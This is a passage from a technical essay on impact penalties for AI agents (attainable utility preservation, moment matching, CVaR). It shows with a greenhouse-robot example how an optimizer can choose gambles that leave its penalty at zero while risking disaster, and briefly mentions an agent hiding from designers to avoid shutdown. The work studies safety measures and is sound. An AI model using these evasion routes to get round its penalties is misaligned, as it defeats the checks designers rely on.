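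The robot could even get the penalty for option B down to zero. A controller that never failed would raise the expected value of the square-root goal slightly, from 70.5 to 70.7, because it removes the variation due to the weather. Adding a small chance of killing every seedling and an equal chance of saving every seedling lowers it again. If each of these happened 0.43% of the time, each goal would have the same expected value as after doing nothing. There are 101 possible numbers of survivors, whose probabilities must sum to 1, and only two expected values to match, so the distributions with zero penalty form a space with 98 dimensions, and this is one point in it.

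Two goals are enough, however many outcomes there are, when the outcome of doing nothing is certain. If exactly 50 seedlings would survive after doing nothing, any spread around 50 that keeps the mean at 50 lowers the expected value of the square-root goal. No action can therefore change the distribution without changing at least one of the two expected values. The robot could exploit the square-root goal above only because the baseline was already uncertain.

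Adding auxiliary goals can fully repair the penalty for a single quantity that the designer knows about. A hundred goals of the form "at least k seedlings alive", for k from 1 to 100, determine the whole distribution of the number of survivors. But designers can't list every quantity that matters. If it also matters which seedlings survive, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, or about 10³⁰, and a complete list of goals would be too long to be practical.

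### What Turner proves

AUP addresses this by drawing goals at random. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves two results that seem to justify this approach.

In a finite deterministic process with |S| states, the optimal values for |S| reward functions, one for each state, determine the whole environment up to the names of states and actions. Each function gives a reward of 1 in its own state and 0 everywhere else. The optimal value shrinks by a factor of γ for every step between the agent and the rewarded state, so the values show which states can reach it in one step. Repeating this for every rewarded state gives a complete map of the moves.

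Turner shows that the result fails when actions have random effects. Suppose an agent can move to state 2 or state 3 with certainty, then gains a third action that leads to state 2 with probability p and otherwise to state 3. Under any reward function, this gamble is no better than the best sure move, so adding it doesn't change any optimal value. Someone who knew the optimal values for every reward function still couldn't tell whether the gamble was available, or what p was.

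This doesn't mean that AUP misses the gamble when the agent takes it, because the penalty uses the Q-value of the action taken. Turner's other result covers that comparison. Let Δ and Δ′ be the distributions over next states after the action and after doing nothing. The attainable utility distance between them is

d(Δ, Δ′) = E_R | E_Δ[V_R(s)] − E_Δ′[V_R(s)] |

where V_R(s) is the optimal value of state s for reward function R, and the outer average runs over a whole distribution of reward functions. Turner assumes that this distribution is continuous and that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. He then proves that d is a metric. In particular, it is zero only if Δ and Δ′ are identical. The AUP penalty, when averaged over its goals, is an estimate of this distance from a random sample of reward functions, multiplied by λγ.

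The proof rests on a lemma that, for any two different distributions over states, a randomly drawn reward function has probability zero of giving both the same expected optimal value. So if the number of survivors is part of the state, a single random goal would almost certainly give option A a penalty above zero, unlike the linear goal, for which the expected values balanced exactly.

### Choosing the action after the goals

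By the lemma, a random goal will almost certainly detect any given change, but the dimension count shows that any given set of goals misses some changes unless there are nearly as many goals as outcomes. These results are compatible because the lemma applies to a change fixed before the goals are drawn, whereas an optimizer chooses its action after the goals are set.

Computer scientists have studied the same gap in algorithms that compress long lists of numbers. A linear sketch replaces a list of n numbers with r weighted sums of them, using random weights. *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) distinguishes two guarantees for such sketches. Under a "for each" guarantee, random weights will probably work for any one fixed list. The stronger "for all" guarantee requires the same weights to work for every list. For auxiliary goals, the list is the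 change in the probabilities, and each goal's values are one set of weights. A few random goals have the weaker "for each" guarantee.

Hardt and Woodruff prove that an attacker can exploit this without seeing the weights. The attacker submits lists and learns only whether the algorithm classifies each one's Euclidean length as short or long. Random lists classified as long tend to lie slightly more in the directions that the sketch measures. By combining many of these lists, the attacker can recover one measured direction almost exactly, then repeat the process for the others. Once the attacker knows nearly all of them, it can submit lists that lie almost entirely in the unmeasured directions, which the sketch can't reliably distinguish from a list of zeros. The attack works on every linear sketch unless r is almost as large as n, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with r.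 *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (2026) shows that on the order of r² queries are enough to defeat any linear sketch for this problem.

An AUP agent is in a better position than this attacker. If it plans with a model, it computes the auxiliary Q-values itself and can search for a balanced action directly. If it learns by trial and error, it receives the size of the penalty after each action, which is more informative than a yes or no. The designer is still protected if the agent has no action that moves the probabilities in an unpenalized direction. The dimension count gives the number of unpenalized directions, but not how many of them the agent can use. An agent that can write arbitrary scripts has many more chances to find a balanced action than a robot with five possible moves.

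Some earlier work on sketches, which Hardt and Woodruff discuss, avoids the problem by drawing new weights for each query. The equivalent for AUP would be to draw new goals after the agent has committed to an action. An agent that couldn't predict the draw would then face an expected penalty proportional to the attainable utility distance, which is above zero for any real change. This would take a lot of computation because each new goal needs its own Q-values, and in Turner's larger experiments a neural network took a million training steps to learn them for one goal. Drawing new goals at every step also doesn't help if the agent sees them before it acts.

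### Small penalties for rare disasters

Even the full distance, averaged over all reward functions, guarantees only that the penalty is above zero. Suppose the week ends in one of 101 states, one for each number of surviving seedlings from 0 to 100, and a random goal gives each state a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If 50 seedlings would certainly survive, an action that makes it 51 changes the value of a random goal by 1/3 on average. Replacing the certain 50 with option B changes it by about 0.006 on average, 57 times less. Option B moves only 2% of the probability, and because the rewards are independent, a change from 50 survivors to 0 counts no more on average than a change from 50 to 51.

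The distance works better when the agent can move between some of the states. Turner proves that the distance is below 1 if the agent can move in one certain step from any possible result of the action to any possible result of doing nothing, and back in one certain step. For changes that the agent can't reverse, the distance can approach 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for γ = 0.996. The penalty for destroying a box can therefore be much larger than the penalty for moving it. But the penalty is still proportional to probability, so a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster adds at most 2.5.

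AUP did better in Turner's experiments than this suggests. In the small grid-based test worlds, five random auxiliary goals were enough to avoid the side effects. Turner also tested AUP in SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. SafeLife has billions of states, yet AUP did well with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from what the agent saw while exploring at random. On the task with randomly appearing cells, the AUP agent caused 39% of the side effects that an agent trained without a penalty did, and earned 11% more reward.

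Turner's explanation is again that attainable utilities for different goals move together, so destroying a pattern changes the attainable utility of almost any goal. That is good evidence that AUP protects against ordinary damage, but much weaker evidence about gambles whose gains and losses cancel in expectation. The grid worlds were deterministic, so they contained no gambles, and the damage in SafeLife was the kind that correlated goals detect most easily. Correlation also makes additional goals less useful. If thirty goals nearly always rise and fall together, they supply nearly the same equation thirty times, and many more than n − 31 directions are almost free. Turner was surprised by his SafeLife results for four and eight goals, because adding goals had reduced side effects in the grid worlds.

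### Dilution

If the designer thinks of the customer who needs forty seedlings, they can add the goal "at least forty alive". Option A lowers that goal's expected value from 1 to 1/2. If it is the only goal, the scaled penalty with λ = 0.67 is 0.335, enough to make the robot take a safe route worth 0.95 instead. But if the designer adds it to 29 goals that option A leaves unchanged, each with an attainable utility of 1 after doing nothing, the penalty is only 0.011 and the robot turns the valve.

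This happens because AUP averages the penalty over the goals, dividing by their total scale or, in Turner's later version, by their number. Each goal that misses a change therefore lowers the penalty for it. Multiplying λ by 30 would restore the penalty for option A, but it would also multiply the penalty for changes that all the goals detect. In the test worlds, such a large λ would stop the agent from ever finishing.

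The designer could use the largest change in any goal instead of the average. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) do something similar in a different setting in *Be Considerate*. Their agent acts before others do and is uncertain which value function describes how well the others will do. The researchers define one version of the agent's reward using the average over the possible value functions, and another using the lowest value among them, which they say may be desirable for avoiding rare disastrous outcomes.

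Penalizing only the largest change across the auxiliary goals ends the dilution, but it makes the agent more timid. A change that affects one goal in thirty is penalized as much as a change of the same size that affects all of them, and a single badly estimated Q-value can block a harmless action. Changes that leave all thirty Q-values the same still go unpenalized, since the largest of thirty zeros is zero. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with a version of their reward that gives no credit for improvements over the initial state. The best policy under that reward might still cause harm and do just enough good to offset it.

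### Totals over time

Most auxiliary goals pay out over many steps. An additive reward assigns a payment to each state and action at each step and adds the payments up. Its expected total is

Σ d_h(s, a) · r_h(s, a)

where r_h(s, a) is the payment at step h, d_h(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at that step, and the sum runs over all steps, states and actions. The probabilities d_h(s, a) make up the occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected total for every additive reward. The converse also holds, since a reward that pays only for one action in one state at one step has an expected total equal to that entry of the occupancy measure. All additive rewards together therefore determine the occupancy measure and nothing else.

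Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, point out that this leaves out the distribution of the total. Suppose the robot plants a tray every morning for ten days. Each tray yields ten seedlings if the robot waters it and none if it doesn't. A van collects the tray every evening, so the robot finds the greenhouse in the same state each morning. The robot could flip a coin each day to decide whether to water, or it could flip one coin on the first day and follow that result for all ten days.

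On any given day, the robot waters with probability 1/2 under both plans. Any reward that is a sum of separate daily scores therefore has the same expected total under both, however each day is scored. With fresh coins, the total number of seedlings has a variance of 10 × 25 = 250, and the van leaves empty about one time in a thousand. With one coin, the total is either 0 or 100, with a variance of 2,500, which is the same distribution as under option A.

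The expected total AUP penalty is the same for both plans, whether AUP uses thirty auxiliary goals or infinitely many. This is because the penalty depends only on the current state and action, which makes it an additive reward.

Lazzati and Metelli study imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's recorded behaviour. Standard methods try to match the expert's occupancy measure, and use policies that depend only on the current state and the time. Lazzati and Metelli measure the error of these policies with the Wasserstein distance, which is the largest difference in expected value over all goals that change by at most one point per point of outcome. They prove that even in a task with only three steps, where the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, every such policy can be at least 0.5 away from the expert's distribution of total reward. In their simulations on small random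 tasks with five steps, a standard method that copies the expert's choices in each state had an average error of 0.072 after 300 examples and still had one of 0.068 after 10,000. A version that also kept track of the reward so far had an error of 0.005.

Tracking the running total works for impact penalties too. If the state includes the number of seedlings delivered so far, a goal can give a reward on the last day that is any curved function of the total and still be additive. But the designer has to know which total to track, and Lazzati and Metelli have no practical algorithm for when the reward is unknown.

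A more general approach is to compare what happens in individual runs. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) defines a random occupancy measure, which records how much time the agent spends in each state during a single run, with later visits counting for less. An agent that learns the distribution of this measure can compute the distribution of total reward for any reward that depends only on the state, without further learning. The ordinary occupancy measure is the average of the random one over runs. If the state also recorded whether the robot had just watered, this average would be the same under both plans, but with one coin the robot would water every time or never in a given run, while with fresh coins it would water some of the time in most runs.

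### Goals that fail together

Every comparison so far has involved one goal at a time. Suppose there are two greenhouses, each with its own heater, and each heater fails half the time, independently of the other. The robot connects both greenhouses to a single heater that also fails half the time. The outcome distribution for each greenhouse is unchanged, so even a penalty that compared each greenhouse's full distribution before and after would be zero. But the probability of losing both greenhouses has risen from 25% to 50%, so a customer who could buy from either one now leaves with nothing twice as often.

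If the penalty compares averages, a goal that adds the two greenhouses together doesn't detect the change, because the expected total is the same. A goal worth 1 if at least one greenhouse survives detects it, since its expected value falls from 0.75 to 0.5. By Turner's lemma, almost any goal drawn at random over the joint states of the two greenhouses would also detect it. So does a goal worth 1 only if both survive, but its expected value rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so a penalty that counted only losses would miss the change. A reward based on the worst-off goal in each final state, as in the second version by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, would rise in the same way and favour the shared heater, because both greenhouses survive together more often.

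Checking every pair of goals isn't enough either. Suppose three greenhouses each fail independently half the time, and the robot rewires them so that either exactly one fails or all three do, with each of the four combinations equally likely. Any two of them still fail together 25% of the time, but the chance that all three fail together rises from 12.5% to 25%.

Thirty goals that can each succeed or fail have 30 individual failure probabilities and 435 pairs. Their full joint distribution has 2³⁰ − 1 free probabilities, more than a billion. A designer worried about losing several things at once therefore has to decide which combinations matter and add goals for them, such as keeping at least one greenhouse alive.

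## Matching the mean, variance and higher moments

The square-root goal detected options A, B and C because it was a curved function of the outcome, but the choice of curve was arbitrary. Powers of the outcome are a more systematic choice. Statisticians call the average of a power a moment. The first moment is the mean. Subtracting the mean before taking powers gives the central moments, which are easier to interpret:

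cⱼ = E[(X − μ)ʲ]

Here X is the outcome and μ is its mean. The second central moment, c₂, is the variance. The third, which measures skew, is positive when the more extreme outcomes lie above the mean, negative when they lie below it, and zero for any symmetric distribution. The fourth depends heavily on outcomes far from the mean, since doubling a deviation multiplies its fourth power by 16.

To build an impact penalty from moments, the designer chooses how many to compare, k, and gives each one a weight aⱼ. For each auxiliary goal, the designer then works out the moments of the outcome after the action and after doing nothing, and adds up the weighted differences:

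Penalty = Σⱼ aⱼ · |cⱼ(action) − cⱼ(no-op)|

The sum runs from j = 1 to k, and c₁ here stands for the mean itself.

Zellinger, Moser and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks via Moment Alignment*, use this formula to train a classifier on one kind of data, such as reviews of kitchen appliances, so that it also works on another, such as reviews of books. For values between a and b they suggest the weights 1/(b − a)ʲ, which cancel the units. In the greenhouse, these weights are 1/100 for the mean, 1/10,000 for the variance, and so on. With four moments, the results are:

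| | Mean | Variance | Third central moment | Fourth central moment | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 50 | 50 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Option A | 50 | 2,500 | 0 | 6,250,000 | 0.307 |
| Option B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 125,000 | 0.0012 |
| Option C | 50 | 500 | 20,000 | 1,050,000 | 0.075 |
| Option D | 80 | 50 | 0 | 5,000 | 0.300 |

Variance alone is enough to detect options A and C. With λ = 0.67, option A loses 0.21 of its task reward, so the robot takes a safe route worth 0.95 instead. Option C loses 0.05, which makes it worth about as much as the safe route.

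Option B has the same mean, variance and skew as doing nothing, even though it carries a 1% chance of killing every seedling. The controller removes the weather's variance of 50, and the rare extremes add 0.02 × 2,500 = 50. The fourth central moment is 125,000 for option B and 5,000 for doing nothing, but its weight is so small that the penalty for option B is no larger than the penalty for changing the average by 0.12 seedlings.

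### Choosing the weights

Zellinger and colleagues prove that, with their weights, the most a moment can contribute shrinks as its order rises. This suits their purpose because it keeps the high moments from dominating the low ones. But it is a drawback in an impact penalty, because a rare disaster shows up mainly in the high moments.

The designer could instead take the j-th root of each moment before comparing, so that every difference is measured in seedlings. The fourth roots are 18.8 for option B and 8.4 for doing nothing, so the measure would penalize option B as much as a change of 10.4 in the average. However, the roots are very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If doing nothing would certainly leave 50 seedlings alive, an option that added a one-in-a-million chance of 0 and the same chance of 100 would change the fourth root by 1.9 seedlings.

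Subtracting the mean first matters whatever the weights. Without that step, a shift in the average changes every power of the outcome, so the penalty counts the same shift k times. With the weights in the table, option D would have a penalty of 1.44 and option A a penalty of 1.04, so the robot would rather risk the whole greenhouse on a coin flip (A) than save thirty extra seedlings (D).

### Spread over outcomes and spread over goals

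The variance in the table measures how much the outcome for one goal varies from run to run. A designer can also measure how much an action's effects vary from goal to goal. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a measure of this kind, for checking that an optimization procedure is value-neutral, meaning that it doesn't serve some goals better than others:

neutrality = standard deviation over goals y of [V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op)]

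The procedure f produces a policy for a goal y, and V_y is the expected return for that goal. AUP averages the absolute changes in expected return across goals, while Hubinger takes the standard deviation of the signed changes. A procedure that raises the expected return for every goal by 5 points therefore scores zero on Hubinger's measure, however large its effect on the world.

Because each entry is an expected value, this standard deviation misses the same gambles as AUP. Suppose there are 100 goals, one for each seedling's survival, and each seedling has a 1/2 chance of surviving if the agent does nothing. Option A leaves all 100 chances at 1/2, so the changes and their standard deviation are zero, even though the number of survivors now has a standard deviation of 50. Conversely, an action that is certain to move 10 points from one goal to another has a spread over goals but none over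 outcomes. To detect option A, a designer has to compute the variance within each goal before combining the goals.

Even then, the penalty doesn't detect that goals fail together, as with the two greenhouses on one heater, unless it also includes their covariance, the average product of the two deviations from the mean. If survival counts as 1 and failure as 0, the shared heater raises the covariance from 0 to 1/4. The rewiring of three greenhouses from the previous section leaves every covariance at 0 and changes only the average product of all three deviations. Zellinger and colleagues leave such mixed moments out of their experiments and still get better results than comparable methods, but an impact penalty without them would not detect the shared heater. Including them takes much more computation, because with thirty goals it raises the number of moments up to the fourth order from 120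 to 46,375.

### When variance falls

The absolute value also penalizes an action for reducing variance. A controller that never failed would have a penalty of 0.005, about four times that of option B. As with the energy distance, the robot can lower its penalty by adding a small chance of disaster. Counting only increases in the variance and the fourth moment would fix this. The controller that never failed would then have no penalty, and option B would still have a penalty of 0.0012.

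A fall in variance can also be a warning sign. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world after an AI is switched on with the world in which it never is. They expect that the future could go in many directions without a powerful AI, but that a powerful AI with no constraints would steer it towards the few outcomes that suit its goal. They suggest looking for this narrowing by comparing descriptors of the two distributions over future worlds, such as their means, variances and peaks. A penalty that counted only increases in variance would miss it.

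These descriptors depend on how the designer measures the distance between two worlds, so Armstrong and Levinstein want them to stay similar under many natural distance measures. They also warn that the AI might highly optimize the world while keeping the distribution "formally similar" to the baseline. They hope a robust enough statistical description would rule this out.

For any single outcome, no statistical description can be robust enough. Suppose the robot locks the heating to a program that ignores the weather and draws a random number to decide whether 40, 50 or 60 seedlings survive, with the usual probabilities. Every moment then matches the baseline, because the distribution is the same, yet the robot's program now controls the greenhouse. Only a different outcome, such as the indoor temperature, could reveal the change. (Armstrong and Levinstein's main proposal, which compares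 the probabilities of whole combinations of features, covers far more outcomes.)

### How much a match leaves open

Option B's match with doing nothing is an example of a general pattern. A distribution on n points has n positions and n probabilities. The probabilities have to add up to 1, which leaves 2n − 1 free numbers. These are enough to match the first 2n − 1 moments of any continuous distribution for which those moments exist.

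For example, three points can match the first five moments of a normal distribution. With mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the normal distribution's first six moments are 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 and 15. The three points are −a, 0 and a, with probabilities p, 1 − 2p and p, so the odd moments are zero by symmetry. Matching the second moment requires 2pa² = 1, and matching the fourth requires 2pa⁴ = 3. Dividing the second equation by the first gives a² = 3, so a ≈ 1.73 and p = 1/6. The sixth moment doesn't match, because it is 2 × 1/6 × 27 = 9 instead of 15. If a harvest were normally distributed around 50 kilograms with a standard deviation of 10, a world with only three possible harvests, 32.7, 50 and 67.3 kilograms, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, would match it in the first five moments.

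An optimizer can use more points than the minimum and put one of them wherever it likes, within limits. Suppose an action leads to the following numbers of survivors:

| Seedlings alive | Probability of each |
|---|---|
| 0 or 100 | 0.01% |
| 40 or 60 | 8.08% |
| 42 or 58 | 26.04% |
| 50 | 31.73% |

This distribution has the same first five moments as doing nothing, apart from rounding, but still gives a one-in-ten-thousand chance that everything dies. Matching more moments does limit how likely that outcome can be. Its probability can be at most about 2% if two moments match, and about 0.04% if four do.

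The two distributions differ in their sixth central moment, which is 3.4 million against 500,000. No other distribution has the same first six moments as the one produced by doing nothing. The polynomial (x − 40)²(x − 50)²(x − 60)² shows why. It has degree six, so the first six moments determine its average. It is never negative, and its average after doing nothing is zero. Any action that matches all six moments must also give it an average of zero, which is possible only if the outcome is always 40, 50 or 60. The mean and variance then fix the three probabilities.

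The same argument shows that 2r moments are enough for any baseline with r possible outcomes. A baseline with one guaranteed outcome needs only two, which is why the linear goal and the square-root goal together could detect every change from a guaranteed 50. Realistic baselines have many more possible outcomes. Even in this example, the weight on the sixth moment is 1 in 10¹², so the penalty for the distribution above is about three millionths.

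When the baseline has many outcomes, matching the first k moments still keeps the two distributions fairly close. Kong and Valiant (2016) prove in *Spectrum Estimation from Samples* that if outcomes lie between −1 and 1, the Wasserstein distance between the distributions (the measure Lazzati and Metelli used to compare returns) is at most a constant divided by k. Musco, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024) prove the bound with a constant of 36 in *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications*, and believe the constant can be lowered to 2π or less. Even with a constant of 2π, a designer would need to match 63 moments to guarantee a distance of at most 5 seedlings in the greenhouse.

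Better mathematics can't improve this much, because some distributions come close to the bound. *Moments, Random Walks, and Limits for Spectrum Approximation* (2023) shows that for any odd number ℓ there are two distributions between −1 and 1 whose first ℓ − 1 moments are the same and whose Wasserstein distance is at least 2/ℓ. For ℓ = 5, stretched to the range from 0 to 100, one such pair is:

- about 9.5 or 65.5 seedlings with probability 40% each, and 100 with probability 20%
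- about 90.5 or 34.5 seedlings with probability 40% each, and 0 with probability 20%

The two distributions are mirror images with the same mean, variance, skew and fourth moment, and they are 20 seedlings apart. If the first were the baseline, a four-moment comparison would assign no penalty to an action that led to the second, even though the action would create a 20% chance of losing everything.

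### Bounded and unbounded outcomes

If outcomes lie in a bounded range, all the moments together determine the distribution. Schmüdgen (2020), in *Ten Lectures on the Moment Problem*, derives this from the fact that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range arbitrarily closely. The moments give the average of every polynomial in the outcome, and so of every continuous function of it. For the number of surviving seedlings, which can take 101 values, the first 100 moments are enough.

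Without a bound, even infinitely many moments may not be enough. The standard example, which Thomas Stieltjes published in 1894, is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome is normally distributed. If g(x) is its density, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the logarithm, then for any r between −1 and 1 the density

g(x) · [1 + r · sin(2π ln x)]

has exactly the same moments. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying by xʲ moves the bell curve j whole units to the right. The sine wave repeats every unit, so the area it adds and the area it removes cancel for every j. The resulting distributions are far from identical. The chance of an outcome between 1 and 1.65 is about 19% for the lognormal distribution, 31% for r = 1 and 7% for r = −1.

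Adding the rule that the density must have the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, does not single out the lognormal distribution. A 2024 paper claimed that it does, but Berg and Pedersen (2026), in *On the entropy of the log-normal distribution*, disprove the claim by finding a member of this same family with very slightly higher entropy.

Most designers of impact penalties can avoid the problem by using auxiliary goals with bounded rewards, because the moments of a bounded total determine its distribution. For example, if the reward is between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.996, the discounted total can't exceed 250. The problem can arise for goals with no upper limit, such as an amount of money. Even then, Schmüdgen shows that the moments determine the distribution if the probability of large outcomes falls at least exponentially with their size.

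### Estimating high moments

The moments so far have been exact, but a designer usually has to estimate them from a limited number of runs, which may include no rare extremes. Option B's entire fourth central moment comes from the 2% of runs that end with 0 or 100 seedlings. If the designer simulates 50 runs, there is a 36% chance that none of them has an extreme outcome. The estimated variance and fourth moment are then both zero, and the controller appears to work perfectly. Estimating the fourth moment with a standard error of 10% takes about 4,900 runs for option B, compared with 100 for doing nothing.

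A few real measurements can have just as much influence. *Bond-length distributions for ions bonded to oxygen*, a study of crystal structures, includes ten arrangements of oxygen atoms around caesium. Leaving out the two with the longest bonds lowers the skewness from 1.51 to 0.62 and the kurtosis (the fourth central moment divided by the square of the variance, minus 3) from 3.04 to −0.31. A chemist can check whether such an outlier is an error. Discarding outliers would defeat the purpose of an impact penalty, because an outlier may be the disaster that the designer is looking for.

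Errors in the moments also matter more as the number of moments, k, grows. Kong and Valiant's bound multiplies any such error by roughly 3ᵏ. Musco and colleagues note that the estimates have to be accurate to about 1/2ᵏ to get the full benefit of k moments. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so this accuracy takes on the order of 4ᵏ runs, or about a million for ten moments and a trillion for twenty.

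Musco and colleagues avoid this by averaging Chebyshev polynomials instead of plain powers. The first two are T₀ = 1 and T₁ = x, and each later one is Tⱼ = 2x·Tⱼ₋₁ − Tⱼ₋₂. They stay between −1 and 1 over the whole range, so no single run can dominate the average. Errors of roughly 1/k are then small enough, and somewhat larger errors are acceptable for the higher moments.

Chebyshev moments also give option B a much larger penalty, but not because it sometimes kills everything. If 0, 50 and 100 seedlings become −1, 0 and 1, the average of T₄ = 8x⁴ − 8x² + 1 is 0.846 after doing nothing and 1 after option B. That is a difference of 0.154, compared with 0.0012 in the table. Because T₄ equals 1 at 0, 50 and 100, the whole difference comes from runs that used to end at 40 or 60 and now end elsewhere. A controller that never failed would have the same average for T₄ and would also change the average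 of T₂ by 0.04. Under an unweighted sum of the first four Chebyshev moments, its penalty would be 0.194, compared with 0.154 for option B, so the robot would again prefer the controller that sometimes kills everything.

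## Comparing the worst outcomes with CVaR

A designer who mainly fears disasters can compare the worst outcomes directly, since no moment-based penalty isolates the 1% chance that option B kills every seedling.

### Value at risk and CVaR

The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of the outcome. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of all the quantiles up to that level:

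CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du

where F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile. CVaR at 5% is therefore the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. At α = 1 it equals the mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. Banks call it expected shortfall and count from the other end, so their 95% level is the 5% level here.

Under option B, the worst 5% of runs consist of 1% in which every seedling dies and 4% in which 50 survive. CVaR at 5% is therefore (0.01 × 0 + 0.04 × 50)/0.05 = 40, the same as after doing nothing.

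| | VaR at 5% | CVaR at 1% | CVaR at 5% | CVaR at 50% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 40 | 40 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Option A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Option B | 50 | 0 | 40 | 49 | 50 |
| Option C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Option D | 70 | 70 | 70 | 75 | 80 |

Option B's value at risk is ten seedlings better than that of doing nothing. It would be just as good if the controller killed everything 4.9% of the time, because a quantile doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are.

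A common shortcut is to define CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or below the value at risk. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, give this definition only for continuous distributions. For option B the shortcut gives 49.5 because it counts every run that ends at 50, so a designer who used it would conclude that the controller makes the worst weeks better.

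Godbout and Durand also give an equivalent definition of CVaR, which helps in choosing the level. It is the lowest average that an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities, multiplying each by at most 1/α. At 5% the limit is 20, so the adversary can raise the controller's failure rate from 1% to 20%, which gives an average of 0.8 × 50 = 40. At 1% the limit is 100, so failure becomes certain and the average is 0. The adversary can't raise a probability of zero, so a disaster that the agent's model leaves out has no effect on CVaR at any level.

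### Choosing the level, the direction and the role of the mean

The simplest penalty replaces each average in AUP with a CVaR:

Penalty = |CVaR_α(action) − CVaR_α(no-op)|

With CVaR at 5%, option A has a penalty of 40, which reduces the task reward by 0.54 when the scale is 50 and λ = 0.67. The pipe route with the grow lamp has the same penalty. The pipe cracks in 10% of runs, so all of the worst 5% end with no seedlings, and the lamp adds seedlings only in runs where the pipe doesn't crack.

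The level should depend on the rarity of the disasters the designer worries about. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends low levels for uses such as medical advice and higher ones for casual conversation, where too much caution makes a model less useful. A level close to zero would be too strict for most agents because it penalizes any action that could end in disaster, however improbable.

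The designer must also decide whether a rise in CVaR should add to the penalty. If it does, a controller that never fails has a penalty of 10, because it raises the worst weeks from 40 seedlings to 50, while option B has no penalty. As with the energy distance and the moments, the robot can then lower its penalty by adding a 1% chance of disaster. If only falls in CVaR add to the penalty, the robot no longer has this incentive, and the controller that never fails has no penalty.

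An impact measure can use CVaR instead of the mean or alongside it. CVaR alone misses an action after which exactly 40 seedlings survive in every run, although the average falls by ten. But adding the change in CVaR to the change in the mean counts some changes twice. Option D raises both by 30, so its total is 60, compared with 40 for option A. A designer can avoid this double counting by adding the change in the mean to the change in the gap between the mean and CVaR. That gap is 10 both after doing nothing and after option D, so option D's total falls to 30, while option A's stays at 40.

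### What a single level hides

Option C changes only what happens above the tail. The chance that at least 50 seedlings survive falls from 3/4 to 1/6, but neither CVaR nor the mean shows this change, because the worst 5% of runs still end at 40 and the mean stays at 50.

Option B changes the outcomes within the tail but keeps their average the same. The controller's failure loses 40 seedlings in 1% of runs, and its steadiness adds 10 in the other 4% of bad runs. In general, if a harm has probability p below α and lowers the outcome by L, the rest of the tail has to rise by pL/(α − p) to keep CVaR unchanged. The same kind of compensation defeats AUP, but here the benefit has to occur in the bad runs. At the 1% level, the failure fills the whole tail, so no benefit can offset it and CVaR falls from 40 to 0.

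If only losses count, a penalty based on CVaR also misses any gain in control. Option D raises every outcome by 30, so its penalty is zero. An agent that hides from its designers to avoid being switched off also gets no penalty, whereas AUP penalizes it because AUP counts gains. A designer can instead count changes in the mean in both directions and changes in CVaR only when they are losses. At the 1% level, this gives a penalty of 40 for options A and B, 30 for option D and zero for the perfect controller. Option C's penalty is still zero.

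Options B and C therefore both have a penalty of zero when the measure combines the mean with CVaR at 5%. Some researchers have used the same two numbers to train agents to imitate an expert's attitude to risk, and Lazzati and Metelli object that they capture only "a narrow slice" of the expert's return distribution. In the greenhouse, an action that matches the baseline in both numbers can have at most a 1.04% chance of killing every seedling. Option B, at 1%, is close to that limit.

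### Using several levels

Comparing CVaR at 50% as well reveals option C's effect, a drop from 45 to 40. But if the designer averages the differences at 1%, 5%, 50% and 100%, option C's penalty is only 1.25 (0.017 of the task reward), compared with 11 for option B.

The designer has to subtract the CVaRs at each level before combining the results. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, train agents to maximize weighted sums of CVaRs. These sums are useful as objectives because they can describe many attitudes to risk. But a single weighted sum used as an impact measure has the same problem as an average, because changes at different levels can cancel out. For example, the average of CVaR at 5% and CVaR at 50% is 42.5 after doing nothing. If option B's two extremes each had a probability of 1.36%, its CVaR would be 36.4 at 5% and 48.6 at 50%, and the average would again be 42.5.

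If the differences stay separate, each level fixes the average of one slice of the distribution. For example, the levels 1% and 5% fix the average of the worst 1% and the average of the next 4%. Outcomes can still change within a slice, but not very far, because no outcome in a lower slice can be better than one in a higher slice. In the greenhouse, both slices average 40 seedlings after doing nothing. An action that matches both averages must therefore leave exactly 40 seedlings in all of the worst 5% of runs.

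With more realistic baselines, an action can match the mean and CVaR and still risk a disaster. Suppose the baseline harvest is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60 kilograms. An action that matches its mean and its CVaR at 5% can have about a 1% chance of losing the whole harvest. If the action must also match CVaR at 1%, that chance can be at most about one in 8,000.

This protection disappears if the measure penalizes only decreases in CVaR. A controller that kills everything one time in 500 and otherwise saves 50 seedlings has a CVaR of 40 at the 1% level and 48 at the 5% level. Neither is below the baseline, so the measure does not penalize the controller at either level. Adding more levels leads to a form of stochastic dominance, which requires that CVaR not fall at any level.

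### How investors respond to tail limits

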